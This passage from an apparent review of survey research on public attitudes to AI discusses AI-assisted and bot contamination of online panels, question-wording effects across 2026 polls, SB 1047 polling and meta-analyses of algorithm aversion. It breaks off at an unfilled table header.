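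The distinction between the three problems is useful whoever makes it, because each needs different evidence. The complaint about missing questionnaires and procedures is also fair. Westwood had a good reason to withhold his code, since publishing it would help people commit fraud, but withholding it prevents others from checking the result. Westwood makes a similar complaint about Prolific in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, where he says outsiders cannot verify the company's own study because it has not given them access to its detection tool.

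### How common are AI answers?

Several teams have tried to measure how much people use AI to answer online surveys, and how many respondents are AI agents. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to small groups on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI or who copied and pasted in ways that suggested it. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. This is the Prolific-funded study that Westwood criticised. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports one laboratory's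 experience. Sehgal and colleagues (October 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by Prolific workers.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents with signs of AI help | Prolific (50 people) | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents with signs of AI help | MTurk (49 people) | 83.7% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as AI agents | MTurk | 11–16% |
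| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents flagged as AI agents | All other platforms | 1% or less |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding* | Respondents who failed AI tests | Seven platforms | 6–41% |
| *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* | Submissions that were evidently AI-assisted | One laboratory's studies | Up to 45% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with visible ChatGPT help | Prolific | 1% |

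MTurk's results are poor in both studies that name it. The two figures for MTurk differ so much partly because Xu and Malkin counted people who got help from AI, while Gordon and colleagues looked for automated agents. The respondents Gordon and colleagues flagged resembled older, scripted bots more than modern AI. In Xu and Malkin's test, 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that groups were working together.

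The 8% for Prolific is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also ran a longer version of the survey and one that asked people not to use AI, each with 50 Prolific participants. They flagged one person in the longer version and nobody in the other. In total, they flagged five of the 150 participants, and none of the five admitted using AI.

Sehgal and colleagues, with far more data, found that ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions (about 1%), a rate that did not rise in more than three years. The 5% of workers who used it most, 21 people, were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate would have been 0.4%. A platform could therefore prevent most assisted submissions by finding a few workers, but this has had little success so far. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions,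 including all 60 for which the instructions had clearly forbidden AI and a payment decision was recorded.

This is the best evidence available for Prolific, though it covers only ChatGPT. About three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, so the true rate among them is probably higher. But everyone in this group used ChatGPT at least weekly, so their rate would be higher than that of Prolific workers in general.

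Gordon and colleagues' result depends on how well their tool works. In a trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the 1% or less that they flagged on most platforms might include no AI agents. The trial used four widely available AI agents and one that Prolific had built. The tool might miss an agent designed to avoid detection, which is the kind that concerns Westwood.

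The tests behind the 6% to 41% range wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took them in person. If the error rate were the same online and the tests caught every AI agent, about 4% of respondents on the best platform would be agents. But careless people at home may fail such tests more often than people in a supervised room, so the true rates of AI agents could be lower.

Stefan Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested that bots might have taken part in one of their Prolific studies. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept that the signs they relied on were not enough to show this, but maintain that such studies are vulnerable.

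For now, insincere people seem to be a larger problem than AI on most platforms. Mercer found that 18% of opt-in respondents failed a trap question, while only 1% gave a written answer that was probably AI-generated. He notes that those answers were easy to spot and that he may have missed subtler ones. AI agents have also improved a lot since his 2024 survey. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting the situation even two months ahead.

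Randomly recruited panels are much less exposed to AI-written answers, because people cannot sign themselves up. Pew estimates that someone running five AI accounts on opt-in sites could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's own panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each, so cheating would earn roughly $22 a month.

### Why surveys about AI are more exposed

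AI-written answers may bias a survey about AI, whereas a few in a survey about holidays might add little more than noise, because the people most likely to submit them differ from others in their attitudes to AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in daily ChatGPT use roughly doubled the odds that a worker had help with a submission. Mun and colleagues found that frequent users of generative AI were more favourable to it.

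The risk extends beyond written comments. Among the assisted submissions, 55% contained AI-supplied content for a personal or subjective answer, such as an attitude or preference, and 53% involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. An AI model's rating of how far it trusts AI is not the opinion of any member of the public, and it may be too favourable. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, describes AI-written survey answers as "suspiciously nice".

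There is a hint of this in Xu and Malkin's data. The people they flagged answered six of nine multiple-choice questions differently from the others. For example, the flagged people were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces and less likely to support strict rules on data. But 41 of the 46 flagged people were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific, so the comparison is almost entirely between two platforms, and the differences may have little to do with AI.

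At the rates Sehgal and colleagues found, AI-written answers would have a small effect on a simple percentage. If 17% of people are positive about AI, and an AI model answers positively for 1% of the sample, the poll will show 17.8%. If it does so for 10% of the sample, the poll will show 25.3%.

de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, tested the effect on real data. They removed suspicious answers from four of their own surveys, two of which were about the use of AI. The results of the multiple-choice questions mostly stayed the same, but the themes they identified in the written answers changed more. This suggests that researchers should be most careful with studies that quote people's reasons for accepting or rejecting AI. None of these studies compared surveys about AI with surveys on other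 topics, so the extra risk is plausible but unmeasured.

Deleting suspicious answers can create a new bias, because it removes a larger share of heavy AI users, who are part of the public too, than of other people. Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents are heavy users, and a researcher deletes 10% of them but only 2% of the others. Heavy users then fall from 40% to 38% of the sample, which is a tolerable change. But on a platform like MTurk, where most respondents may be suspect, the sample left after deletion could hardly be representative.

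Some companies leave out the respondents and ask an AI model how the public would answer. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that surveys of simulated people estimated the public mood poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. This is compatible with Ma and Powell's finding that GPT-4o could predict which opinions go together, since that does not require knowing how common each opinion is.

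### What to look for in a sampling statement

The most useful sentence in a survey report explains how the respondents were found. "A nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults" does not explain this, because a company can use the phrase for volunteers weighted by age and sex. Readers should check where the sample came from, such as random home addresses or a named panel, and whether people could sign up themselves. A margin of error does not prove that the selection was random, since anyone can calculate one from the number of respondents.

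Response rates are more informative when a report gives both figures, as Pew does with its 87% and 3%. The list of weighting variables shows which differences the researchers tried to correct. For a poll about AI, it also helps to know whether they compared the sample's use of AI or the internet with an independent figure, and whether people could answer offline.

For an opt-in survey, the report should also give the platform, the dates, and how many respondents the researchers removed and why. The best reports show the main results before and after the removals. A statement that respondents "passed attention checks" is weak reassurance on its own, since AI models can pass them too.

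Roser (2026) sets a good example of disclosure in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. For each of the five US polls he compares, he gives the source of the sample, the number of respondents and the dates. He also explains why he left out opt-in polls and links to the full results.

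## How far do opinion polls on AI depend on the wording of the questions?

Even when a sample represents the public well, the result depends on what the pollster asked. Roser compared five US surveys from 2026 that all used random samples, but each pollster had worded the question about people's overall view of AI differently.

Recent polls on AI asked different questions. Pew Research Center asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Gallup asked whether AI does more harm or more good to society (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), and Ipsos asked whether it is good or bad for society (reported by ABC News in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and Quinnipiac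 University asked about its effect on people's day-to-day lives (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

| Survey | Month (2026) | Respondents | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup | May | 3,270 | 39% more harm | 52% | 9% more good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | 1,320 | 39% negative | 35% | 18% positive |
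| Quinnipiac University | March | 1,397 | 55% more harm | not offered | 34% more good |
| Ipsos for ABC News | October | 2,545 | 57% bad | not offered | 42% good |

More people were negative than positive in every survey, but the positive share ranged from 9% to 42%. The main reason is probably whether the survey offered a middle answer. When it is offered, people with mixed feelings choose it, as do some who would rather not think about the question. Without it, they have to choose the side they lean towards or decline to answer.

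Gallup and Ipsos both asked about society, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of which way people in the middle lean. If the two polls had measured the same opinions, removing the middle answer would have moved about 18 points to the negative side and 33 to the positive side, making about two-thirds of the people in the middle mild optimists. This is only an estimate, because the polls were five months apart and used different words. But it suggests caution with ratios of negative to positive answers, which are nearly six to one in Pew's survey and less than one and a half to one in the Ipsos poll.

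Pew's question also makes people weigh concern against excitement, although someone can feel both. Quinnipiac asked about each separately and found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. People who feel neither have no accurate answer to Pew's question, and some of them probably choose "equally concerned and excited".

The surveys' agreement on direction is stronger evidence than any one of these percentages. Their questions differ in whether they ask for a feeling or a judgement, whether they concern the respondent or the country, and whether they offer a middle answer. Quinnipiac's interviewers telephoned people, while the other four surveys used online panels. A quirk of one format could produce one negative result, but five different formats are unlikely to all tilt the answers the same way. Two other polls from March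 2026 also found more negative than positive views. In an NBC News poll, 57% of registered voters said that the costs of AI outweigh the benefits and 34% said the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). In an online panel, YouGov (2026) found that 47% expected negative effects on society and 16% positive ones.

However, agreement between the results cannot reveal a flaw that all the questions share. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research, warns that a questionnaire can suggest a simple trade-off between benefits and risks and leave out other considerations, as all five questions do.

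The claim in Roser's title that Americans are more negative "no matter how you ask" is too broad. In the same Ipsos poll, 50% said AI is good for them personally and 49% said it is bad. In a November 2025 Fox News poll, half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), 41% said "programs like ChatGPT" were good for America and 40% said they were bad. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. The negative majorities or pluralities come from questions about AI as a whole, mostly about its effect on society.

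### A trend or a new question?

Pew has asked about concern and excitement six times since 2021.

| | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

In 2021, Pew's question began with a definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". In December 2022, Pew dropped the definition and began asking about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Concern rose by only one point in that survey. It rose by 14 points over the next eight months, when the wording stayed the same, so that increase almost certainly reflects a change in opinion. Since then, concern has stayed between 50% and 52%.

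Stable answers to a general question can hide changes in the answers to specific ones. The share of Americans who told Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

In Gallup's polls, the share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The choice of starting year therefore determines whether a report finds a sharp turn against AI since 2025 or almost no change since 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, so the overall figure returned to about its 2023 level partly because older people had become less negative.

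Napolitan's question gave a similar pattern. Opinion was evenly divided in June 2023, favourable by 20 points in July 2025 and evenly divided again that December. Quinnipiac, which has no 2023 figure, found that the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Much of the increase seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion, since that group shrank from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good fell by only four points.

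Three pollsters found that views of AI worsened after mid-2025 or earlier that year. Pew found hardly any change, possibly because people changed their judgement of AI's harms and benefits without changing which feeling was stronger. The recent worsening is fairly well supported, but the earlier improvement appears in only some of the series.

The Swiss study by Baumann and colleagues supports Pew's finding of an earlier shift. A survey company questioned 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, using quotas for age, gender and language region. Acceptance of AI decisions fell significantly in four of seven scenarios. Complete rejection of AI became more common, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%.

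Both waves used the same definition of AI, which makes a wording effect unlikely, but the questionnaires were not identical. In 2022, respondents also rated how well they understood terms such as "neural networks". Baumann and colleagues dropped those questions in 2023 and added one about ChatGPT. Such changes can affect later answers, although one might expect them to affect all seven scenarios. The study also cannot separate the effect of using chatbots from that of reading about them, since the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled over the period.

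### What people picture

Much of the AI that people own or use does not come to mind when they hear the term. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) includes an open question about the first type of AI respondents think of. Chatbots were the most common answer, while only 2% named virtual assistants and fewer than 0.5% named driverless cars. But after Pew explained which devices contain AI, 18% of adults in the same survey said they had a doorbell that uses it, and 13% said they had a vacuum cleaner that does.

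Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, tested how much people's answers depend on what they have in mind. In October 2025 it asked 500 US adults whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer asked what they had been thinking about. Among people who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

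Second Raven's data do not support its conclusion that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, so someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify a negative answer. A better test would randomly ask some people about AI's effects on themselves and others about its effects on society. Still, the result fits the findings of Pew, Fox News and Ipsos, which asked about personal and social effects directly and found a gap between the two.

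How a question describes AI can also change the results. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm and 41% more harm than good. A few months later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans a similar question without that description, and 48% expected more good and 31% more harm.

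Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine hostile machines. But its own poll also differed from Monmouth's in recruiting respondents through Prolific, whose users are more familiar with AI than the public, and in offering more answers between good and harm. Both polls asked, in almost identical words, whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Support was 55% in Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Since the wording was so similar, the sample or another feature of the surveys probably caused most of that gap, and it may have contributed to the reversal too.

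In a 2018 experiment, researchers randomly gave 2,000 Americans one of three versions of a statement, which said that AI, robots, or both should be carefully managed. Average agreement differed by less than a tenth of a point on the answer scale, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the choice between "AI" and "robots" does not matter for that statement. But about 82% of Americans agreed with it, which leaves little room for a different word to raise agreement. In a separate question, the same respondents linked AI, automation, machine learning and robotics with different applications, so the term could matter more where opinion is divided.

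### Answers without an opinion

Some respondents give an answer although they had no view before the pollster asked, and researchers call these answers pseudo-opinions. They become visible when one question includes a "don't know" option and a similar one does not. Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests and offered "don't know enough" as an answer, which 46% chose. On most of its other AI questions, where people had to volunteer that they did not know, between 2% and 13% did so. Of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 83% still gave an opinion on whether it would do more good or harm in their lives.

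That verdict may be a reasonable guess, since people can worry about a technology they do not understand. Annenberg has better evidence on how firm such views are, because it interviewed 1,241 people in both the spring and summer of 2026. Their answers about AI's expected impact on the country correlated 0.64 across the two surveys, compared with 0.66 for how often they said they used AI. Their views were therefore about as stable as their reports of their own behaviour, which would be very unlikely if they had answered at random. But the 0.64 figure is based on only 1,089 people, presumably because the others were unsure in at least one survey.

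Views on particular policies are probably less settled. People's answers on whether they supported building data centres nearby correlated at only 0.55 over the same four months, while opposition rose from 49% to 61%. Some of this instability is real change in opinion, and some must come from people who would give a different answer on another day.

### Being concerned about human survival

In a second Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser adds these together and writes that 73% believe there is a risk. This is defensible if "risk" means any chance at all, but the poll does not show that 73% think AI is likely to threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned,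 because the outcome would be so bad.

In October, Ipsos asked a question that came closer to asking about likelihood, and 33% said AI's growth created a high risk of human extinction. That is a large minority, but less than half of 73%.

Rethink Priorities examined the same ambiguity in 2023, after YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could refer to how likely people thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. When it asked about likelihood, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more about AI's negative effects in daily life. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

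These percentages are three years old and may be far too low now. The difference between concern and expectation is more likely to have lasted, because the two questions mean different things. The figures of 46% for 2023 and 73% for 2026 don't show how much concern changed, because two pollsters asked different questions of different kinds of sample.

The 73% figure also does not show which danger people care about most. In the same September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents causing harm.

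### Support for a pause

In spring 2023, after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on how it described the proposal. One version of its question mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Rethink Priorities then asked a more neutral version, which mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed, and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

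YouGov also tried a version with a short statement of opposition and found 60% support, so adding the other side made little difference within its polls. The balanced wording could explain the lower figure, but so could the sample or Rethink Priorities' neutral option, which 20% of respondents chose. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version, so Rethink Priorities was right to call the result robust.

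Asking people to choose between several policies can give a different impression of public opinion than a yes-or-no question. In September 2026, Quinnipiac offered four options for what US companies should do, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47% preferred slowing down. Some people who would support a pause in a yes-or-no question may well choose slowing down if they have that option.

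### One bill, three descriptions

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. Polls found support for it ranging from 28% to 77%. *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) is by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted the survey reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). AIPI wrote the questions for *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. All three polls used online interviews.

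| | AIPI, July | Rosenblatt, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions | Create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed; expose small startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols and audits; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
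| Arguments in favour | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Arguments against | Red tape would harm innovation and drive companies away | Companies would leave, taking jobs and investment | It would concentrate power and harm open-source AI |
| Respondents | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
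| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Rosenblatt's question gave only arguments against the bill and described it misleadingly. The American Prospect reports that SB 1047 applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training a model, which is more than a small startup is likely to spend. The Chamber replied that the question used language from the bill. Just before that question, respondents had read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs in five years, which is implausible because the state has only about 18 million jobs.

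The September result is the most informative, because a supporter and a sceptic of regulation agreed on the wording. It is close to AIPI's July result, which suggests that the July question was not badly biased. Support was about the same even though AIPI put the opponents' case last in July and the supporters' case last in September. AIPI ran both polls, however, so the same question asked by an independent pollster would have been better evidence.

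Even within one poll, support depended on what the question covered. In July, 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced models, 53% supported a new state office to enforce them, and 47% wanted their representatives to vote for the bill. In September, 62% supported the bill, but support was 54% when respondents chose between longer arguments from both sides and 48% when they chose between lists of prominent supporters and opponents.

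Many respondents had probably never heard of the bill. In July, 38% were unsure how their representatives should vote on it. Three questions later, AIPI asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option. Almost everyone chose one of the three, and 60% chose "just right". That figure is a poor guide to what Californians thought of the bill, because many of those who chose "just right" had just said they did not know whether they wanted it to pass. The better-worded polls support only the narrower claim that most Californians who read a short description with arguments from both sides favoured the bill.

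### Comparing countries

Translation adds to the problems of wording when polls compare countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* draws on a 2026 survey in 32 countries. Most Americans described AI's current impact on society as mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. Americans were the most likely of the nationalities surveyed to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. People in the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere, as they had been in 2025.

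People in some countries are also more inclined than people in others to agree with any statement. Suppose that half the people in each of two countries are excited about AI products, but that 5% of respondents in one country and 25% in the other agree with everything. A survey asking whether AI products make people excited would show 52.5% agreement in the first country and 62.5% in the second, even though opinion is the same in both.

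This habit cannot by itself explain the result for the English-speaking countries. People who are reluctant to agree would report less excitement, but they would also report less nervousness, and Ipsos found more nervousness in those countries. Subtracting one percentage from the other within each country removes most of the habit's effect, so the gap between nervousness and excitement is a better basis for comparing countries than either figure alone.

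Effects of translation are harder to rule out. Most respondents in the four countries read nearly the same questions in English. Their similar results could come from similar cultures and news coverage, or from an English word such as "nervous" being milder than its translations.

Samples also differ. Ipsos conducts its global surveys mainly online, and in countries where fewer people have internet access, online respondents tend to be richer and better educated than the public, which may make them more favourable to AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 52% of Americans in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their lives, compared with 26% in households earning less than $50,000. If other countries have a similar divide, a sample of mostly well-off people would make a country look more enthusiastic than it is.

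A large difference between countries deserves some confidence if it recurs from year to year on both positive and negative questions. A country's exact place in a ranking of 32 is unreliable, because sampling, translation or answering habits could shift its result by a few points and move it several places.

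## Do experiments show that people prefer humans to AI?

Opinion polls ask about AI in general, usually without naming an alternative. But AI often takes over work that a person used to do, and a bank or hospital planning such a change needs to know whether people would rather deal with the person. Experiments on algorithm aversion test this by comparing AI with a human in the same role. On average, people respond slightly better to the human, but results vary widely, and the average depends heavily on which human the researchers chose for the comparison.

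### How the experiments work

In most of these studies, researchers label the same advice or service as coming from a human or an AI, as in the earlier medical example. Many then ask participants to rate, for example, how much they trust the adviser. Others ask participants to choose between the human and the AI.

A more exacting method measures how far the advice changes people's answers. Participants estimate something, receive the advice, and then give a final answer:

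weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, is advised that it holds 140, and settles on 120. The weight they gave the advice is 20/40, or 0.5. If the average weight is 0.5 for advice labelled "algorithm" and 0.4 for the same advice labelled "person", participants rely more on the algorithm, regardless of what they might say about AI in a poll.

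Giving people identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person isolates the effect of the label, but it also removes most of the real differences between the two. A chatbot may answer faster, cost less or know more than the employee it replaces, or it may do worse. These experiments can show that people rate advice lower because it is labelled as AI, but not whether they would be more satisfied with the AI's service. Luo and colleagues (2019) examined the label and the service separately. According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), they found that a chatbot sold as much as a professional salesperson, but that purchases fell once it disclosed that it was a machine.

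### Aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 article by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to reject it, even when it outperformed the human. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, attribute this to a belief that algorithms err systematically and that human judgement could in principle be almost perfect.

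Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite effect, which they called "algorithm appreciation". According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), they found that people were more likely to follow the same advice when it came from an algorithm, and were often more confident in it, although they knew little about how the algorithm worked.

These findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after watching an algorithm fail, which Logg's participants had not done. Later researchers have used "aversion" for any worse response to AI than to a human, even from people who have never seen the AI make a mistake. The recent meta-analyses test this broader claim.

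### Five meta-analyses

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of whether people prefer AI or humans in settings as different as hiring, medicine and news writing. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered two decades of experiments on consumers. Li and colleagues looked for features of AI systems that designers could change to increase acceptance. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) compared how customers respond to human employees with how they respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) included cases where AI replaced a person and cases where a firm added AI to a process that had none.

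In the table, a negative effect means that people responded worse to AI than to the human or the earlier process.

| Meta-analysis | Effects | Average effect | Tests for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 442 from 163 studies | d = 0.27 for tasks where AI seems more capable and personal treatment unnecessary, −0.50 for others | Mixed |
| Zehnle and colleagues | 440 from 172 studies | d = −0.21 | Results in their analysis code |
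| Li and colleagues | 287 from 136 studies | d = −0.15 | Little sign of bias |
| Gelbrich and colleagues | 943 from 327 studies | r = −0.127 (d of about −0.26) | No sign of bias |
| Srinivasa Raja and colleagues | 468 from 95 articles | Negative | |

The averages are closer to each other than they look. Qin and colleagues emphasise the contrast between two kinds of task, but their supplement gives averages for four groups of tasks, which come to about −0.26 overall when weighted by the number of samples in each. Gelbrich and colleagues report a correlation, which converts to d as 2r / √(1 − r²). They also corrected for measurement error, which makes effects larger. If their scales had a typical reliability of 0.85, the uncorrected d would be about −0.24. After these adjustments, the averages from four of the meta-analyses are between roughly −0.15 and −0.26.

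This is a small difference. With d = −0.21, a randomly chosen person who dealt with the AI would have a 44% chance of giving a better rating than a randomly chosen person who dealt with the human, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

Some of the remaining gap comes from what each team counted. Gelbrich and colleagues included 60 effects on how humanlike the agent seemed, with an average correlation of −0.38. Noticing that a robot is less humanlike than a waiter is not aversion. If all effects had equal weight, leaving these out would weaken the overall correlation from −0.127 to about −0.11. The team also counted some machines with no AI as "automated agents". Li and colleagues counted only measures of acceptance, and only articles from journals and conferences in the top half of their fields. This excluded unpublished studies, so their tests for publication bias are less reassuring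 than they seem.

Srinivasa Raja and colleagues attribute the negative average to prejudice against AI, but it could also reflect a reasonable belief that the AI will do a worse job. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed equally well, and −0.11 when it performed better. People therefore respond to performance, though the −0.23 suggests that a modest dislike of AI remains when performance is the same.

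The five meta-analyses are also not independent confirmations. Together they list 2,580 effects, but many of the underlying experiments probably appear in more than one of them. All five teams searched the same literature, mostly over the same years. Gelbrich and colleagues also looked for studies in the references of earlier meta-analyses, including the one by Zehnle and colleagues. The articles by Dietvorst and Logg are both in Qin's data, and they are so well known that any team with suitable criteria would have found them. If a few influential experiments used flawed scenarios, the same flaws would push several of the averages in the same direction.

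### What an average of −0.21 can forecast

Zehnle and colleagues report a confidence interval of −0.29 to −0.14 for their average effect, so the average is almost certainly below zero. But predicting how people will respond to a new AI service also requires knowing how much the true effects vary from case to case.

The variance of the true effects in their data is 0.249. Of this, 0.110 lies between articles and 0.140 between effects in the same article. The standard error of the average is 0.038. The 95% prediction interval is therefore:

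−0.21 ± 1.97 × √(0.249 + 0.038²) = −0.21 ± 0.99

This range runs from −1.20, a strong preference for the human, to 0.78, a strong preference for the AI. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 34% favour AI. About 28% are below −0.5, which is at least a medium-sized aversion to AI, and 8% are above 0.5.

More experiments of the same kind would hardly narrow the interval, because its width comes almost entirely from real differences between cases. Even if researchers knew the average exactly, the interval would still be about −1.19 to 0.77.

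More than half of the variance lies within articles. Authors often test several tasks, groups or questions in one article and get considerably different results. The prediction interval for the average effect in a new article is narrower, from about −0.87 to 0.45, but still includes clear preferences in both directions.

Li and colleagues' results vary just as much. The middle half of their effects runs from −0.43 to 0.26, so at least a quarter favour AI. It is fair to say that people prefer humans to AI on average, but that average is a poor guide to what they will prefer in a particular hospital, shop or court.

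### Which human, and how many options?

In 355 of the 440 effects that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, the human in the comparison was an expert, such as a doctor or a financial adviser. These effects averaged −0.27. When the human was not an expert, the average was 0.01, meaning almost no preference.

The overall average thus partly reflects which humans researchers chose to compare with AI. If 81% of the comparisons had used non-experts and 19% experts, instead of the reverse, these two figures would give an average of about −0.04. Neither mix is the correct one, because the relevant comparison depends on the situation. A patient whose doctor is about to hand diagnosis over to an AI would compare it with the doctor. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer may compare a chatbot with a friend's opinion.

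Gelbrich and colleagues found a similar pattern, but only for algorithms. People responded more negatively to algorithms that took over roles needing high expertise, but there was no clear effect for chatbots or robots. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, aversion is also often stronger among people who are experts in the subject.

It may also matter whether each person judges both the AI and the human or only one of them. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.38 when participants judged both and −0.19 when they judged only one. Seeing both draws attention to the difference between them, so people who would have rated an AI adviser 5 out of 7 on its own may give it 4 when they also see a human adviser.

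In studies where each person judges both the AI and the human, effects can also be larger because researchers sometimes divide the average difference by the spread of the differences instead of the spread of the ratings. If people's ratings of the AI and the human correlate at 0.875, the spread of the differences is half as large, so d doubles for the same ratings. Careful meta-analysts convert all the studies to the same scale, but they need the correlation to do so, and articles often omit it.

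Qin and colleagues also found that AI did better when each person saw only one option, but Li and colleagues found no difference (0.009, p = 0.90) after adjusting for 21 other characteristics. Zehnle and colleagues tested about 20 characteristics, so it would not be surprising to get one result as strong as theirs (p = 0.04) by chance. The effect of showing both options is plausible but uncertain.

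Experiments that show participants both a human and an AI option can be realistic, and so can those that show only one. A bank may let customers choose between an adviser and an automated service, while a patient may be told that an AI read the scan.

### Is resistance an artefact of the method?

Zehnle and colleagues make the stronger claim that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". On *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, the web page where they share their data and code, they say the effects shrink as studies become more realistic.

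This would matter a great deal if true, because most of the studies are not realistic. About 95% of the effects come from outside field settings, 88% from studies in which participants had no real stakes, such as pay that depended on their decisions, and 85% from studies that measured something other than behaviour. The published comparisons can be used to check whether it is true.

| Feature of the study | Effects with it | Average with it | Average without it | p-value of the difference |
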